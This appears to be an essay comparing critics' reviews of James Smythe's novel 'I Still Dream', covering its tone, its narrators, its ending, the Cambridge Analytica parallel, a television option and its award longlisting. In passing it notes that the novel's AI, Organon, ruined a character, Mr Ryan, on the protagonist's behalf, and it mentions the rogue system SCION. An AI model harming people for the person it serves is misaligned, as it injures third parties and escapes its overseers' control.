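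The quotations on the jacket are a poorer guide than the blogs. On its page for the hardback, The Borough Press quotes Alex Preston, in the *Guardian*, calling the novel the best fictional treatment of AI's "possibilities and horrors" that he has read. On a later page, the publisher moves this line to the top and credits it only to the *Guardian*. Readers would easily mistake it for the verdict of the paper's review, which Barekat wrote. The later page also credits the *Observer*'s "Utterly engrossing" to a list of summer books, so it probably comes from a short recommendation. The *Sunday Times* praises a "superbly evocative" book about several kinds of intelligence, but the quotation doesn't mention the plot.

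The Irish Times reviewed the book very favourably but complained about the opening pages and the climax. The jacket quotation joins "sad, beguiling" from the review's first paragraph to "a beautiful mixtape" from its last, and leaves out the complaints in between.

### A warning or a hopeful book?

Barekat read the novel mainly as a disaster story. Mond, writing in the science fiction magazine *Locus*, sees the disaster too, and mentions the references to Skynet and to *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. But he thinks Smythe has moved AI fiction beyond the usual warning about human arrogance. He is excited by Organon, an AI that could "argue, cajole, and persuade us to be better people". He calls this idea radical and fresh, and writes by the end of the review that "right now we need Organon."

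Mond overstates the novelty of a computer therapist. In Frederik Pohl's *Gateway* (1977), the hero spends much of the book arguing with a computer psychoanalyst. The fresher idea in *I Still Dream* is that the patient built her own therapist. Mond also admires Organon's impartiality, which is odd because it ruined Mr Ryan on Laura's behalf.

Other reviewers mostly agree with Mond about the tone. I on the Arts' *"I Still Dream" Gives Us Hope for the Tech Apocalypse* (2019) finds the novel "not technophobic, and only mildly alarmist", because technology's effects depend on the people behind it. The reviewer's advance copy advertised a blend of David Mitchell's *Cloud Atlas* and the television series *Black Mirror*. The review objects to both comparisons, arguing that *Black Mirror* is too fearful about technology and that Mitchell's *The Bone Clocks* is a closer match. *The Bone Clocks* does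 seem closer, as it also follows one woman from her teens into old age, with several narrators and large jumps in time.

GeekDad calls Smythe's novels "Black Mirror in literary form", but doesn't think he expects anything like Skynet. It also says Smythe makes no comment on the rights and wrongs of collecting data, which is hard to accept when the book's central disaster is the data release. Herbert puts it better when she says the novel isn't preachy.

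In the hardback's blurb, the publisher asks whether Organon might be the only thing that can stop humanity from hurting itself. But on a later page, it asks whether Organon will save humanity "or lead it to extinction", which makes Laura's program sound like the threat.

Herbert finds the novel both dystopian and hopeful, "although not at the same time", which may explain why Barekat and Mond read it so differently. The chapters in which SCION spreads and fails are a disaster story, but the novel continues well past the data release and ends with Organon and an old woman who is losing her memory. Mond's description fits the whole book better than Barekat's, which fits the plot of the middle.

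### Laura's voice and the other narrators

Barekat complains that the prose has too many trite epiphanies and that Smythe keeps using the word "weird". The Irish Times, more mildly, finds Laura's voice in the 1997 chapter "a tad prosaic" and easy to dismiss as middling young adult fiction with a bit of Nick Hornby. It says the novel becomes gripping about 20 pages in, when the noises of Laura's computer have begun to seem purposeful, Mr Ryan is taking a suspicious interest in Organon, and the reader realises what is wrong with the cat.

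Laura sounds 17 all week, but she begins to report things whose importance she can't see, and then her plainness helps. When she describes Stub's decline, she is only talking about a cat, whereas a more literary narrator would have noticed the theme and pointed it out.

"Weird" suits Laura at 17, in 1997, when she also says "icky" and calls herself "a dick". Her age no longer excuses the word as she gets older, and Charlie, who also uses it, is an adult with a job. But the word sometimes works well. The Irish Times enjoys the book's sounds, including a "weird hum" of light.

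The epiphanies are harder to defend. Smythe undercuts some of them, as when the family computer burns out the day after Laura admires computers for never forgetting, but he seems to mean others seriously. He appears to endorse Daniel's line about empty spaces waiting to be filled, since the novel has a missing father and ten-year gaps. Laura would naturally treasure the line because it is one of the last things Daniel told her. But Barekat has a point, because it is still a bit trite.

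GeekDad defends the period detail, which other novelists often use as an easy way to please readers of a certain age. The review finds that the references in *I Still Dream* belong to the characters, whereas those in Ernest Cline's *Ready Player One* are more like prompts to remember things. The opening chapter supports this, because Laura's rules about blank cassettes and original recordings show how she thinks about memory, and they would work for a reader who had never owned a cassette. Still, it probably helps to have lived through the period. Runalong The Shelves' reviewer, who praises the portrait of 1997, remembers being taught about email at university that year.

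Reviewers also disagreed about how close they felt to the characters. The Irish Times found much of the book's pleasure in landing in somebody's head without knowing who was talking. Yzabel had no trouble following the narrators who don't introduce themselves, such as Charlie and Cesar, and thought Laura's view alone would have been constricting. But Yzabel also felt "some invisible barrier" between reader and characters, and wanted Smythe to develop them further. Runalong The Shelves, by contrast, admired Laura's progress from school misfit to troubled genius to a woman who can make her own choices.

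Laura herself may be part of the barrier. Herbert observes that she doesn't seem able to communicate effectively with anyone except Organon. She habitually keeps her replies to herself, so she is bound to seem distant, although the reader, unlike her family, can read them. The ten-year gaps must contribute too.

Herbert puts "nice guy" in quotation marks when she describes Charlie, a narrator who believes he is interesting and thoughtful but is really impulsive. She is judging the character rather than the writing, so Smythe can evidently make a narrator annoying on purpose. This makes it more likely that Laura's flatness at 17 is also deliberate.

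### The climax, the father's secret and the last chapter

The Irish Times thought some of the thriller plot ended "less in a bang than a whimper" and found the villains, SCION included, "more sad than bad". It forgave this because it thought the book was really about love and the traces people leave behind. Herbert didn't share this reservation and read many of the chapters "with bated breath". The Nerd Daily admitted that a disaster involving private information is "more prosaic than a robot uprising", but found the consequences just as frightening.

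The ten-year gaps probably account for some of the anticlimax. According to Blue Book Balloon, the plot includes elements that could come from a conventional thriller, such as whistleblowers, a crusading journalist and Laura's struggle to secure her father's legacy in the industry. But the reader sometimes sees an episode unfold and learns how it turned out only in a later section. Blue Book Balloon likes this because it lets events take a realistic length of time. It also weakens the climax, because the characters have had years to get used to the outcome by the time the reader learns it.

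Yzabel found the pace a little slow at times and thought the novel hovered between character-driven and story-driven without fully managing either. Mond minded this much less. He credited SCION with the drama but thought the book's real strength lay in its relationships, including Laura's decision about whether to have a child.

Mond and Blue Book Balloon disagree more sharply about Daniel's disappearance. Mond calls the discovery of his letter "heartbreaking". Blue Book Balloon found the explanation interesting but one of the less satisfying parts of the novel, because it did not live up to an absence that had driven the whole story. Mond is responding to the moment Laura hears from her father after fifty years, which can devastate her whatever the letter says, while Blue Book Balloon is judging the solution to a mystery. The blog partly withdraws its complaint by suggesting that the drama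 was always in the personal scenes. That is generous to Smythe, who should expect readers to be curious about an answer he withholds for most of a 400-page book.

Only the last chapter really disappointed Yzabel, who says it "dragged on making the same point several times" and should have been much shorter. Neither GeekDad nor Herbert addresses the repetition. GeekDad calls the ending hopeful, heartbreaking and completely fitting, and Herbert finds it sad "without becoming overly sentimental".

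The Irish Times offers the best defence of the closing chapter's repetition, though it is discussing the whole novel. It says viewpoints recur throughout the book and, like software or a failing memory, update or degrade a little each time. The chapter is about memory, so it might repeat itself for the same reason. But readers can understand the reason for the repetition and still be bored by it, and Yzabel's proposed cut would not have removed the idea. Blue Book Balloon, however, wished the whole book had been longer.

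### Timing, television and awards

Reviewers quickly connected the novel with the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018. Nut Press' *Book Review: I Still Dream by James Smythe* (2018) called the book timely "in light of very recent events" on 26 March, before it went on sale. Runalong The Shelves called it "amazingly prescient". The entertainment site Bleeding Cool made the same connection in *Carnival Films Options James Smythe's New Novel, 'I Still Dream'*.

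The word "prescient" only partly fits the novel. Cambridge Analytica had every reason to keep quiet about the data it had taken, whereas SCION publishes what it holds. A closer precedent is the 2015 attack on Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, in which hackers put the details of millions of users online. Smythe could have read about it while planning the novel. The 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal does resemble the novel's years before the data release, when people hand over their information without thinking much about who will end up with it. In *Review of 'I Still Dream' on 'Goodreads'*, a reader called Lavinia points out that the breach in the novel goes deeper and further than the real one.

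In March 2018 Carnival Films, the producer of *Downton Abbey*, optioned the novel, which gave the company the right to develop a television adaptation. Shelf Awareness' *TV: I Still Dream*, citing the trade publication Deadline, reported that Carnival had optioned the book before it was published, that Smythe would write the adaptation and lead a writers' room, and that the company wanted several seasons.

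No series appears to have followed. The Production Guild's profile of Carnival is recent enough to include *The Day of the Jackal*, which began in 2024, but doesn't list *I Still Dream* among the company's main productions. This isn't unusual, as producers option far more books than they film. Bleeding Cool's report also mentions film deals for two of Smythe's other novels, *Way Down Dark* and *The Explorer*. Smythe later wrote for *The Last Kingdom*, a Carnival series.

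The novel won no major award. The book database Author Wars lists a nomination for the British Science Fiction Association's best novel award, but the novel was only longlisted. *BSFA Awards Longlist* (2019), published by the association's journal, Vector, includes *I Still Dream* among 45 novels that members had put forward. Vector's *2018 BSFA Awards Shortlist* (2019) lists five novels and doesn't include it.

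The novel also missed the shortlist for the 2019 Arthur C. Clarke Award, though *The Machine* had been shortlisted five years earlier. Tade Thompson's *Rosewater* won. In *Rosewater resplendent!*, the novelist and critic Nina Allan (2019) was delighted with the winner and found the shortlist interesting, but named *I Still Dream* as one of five other novels she might equally have liked to see on it.
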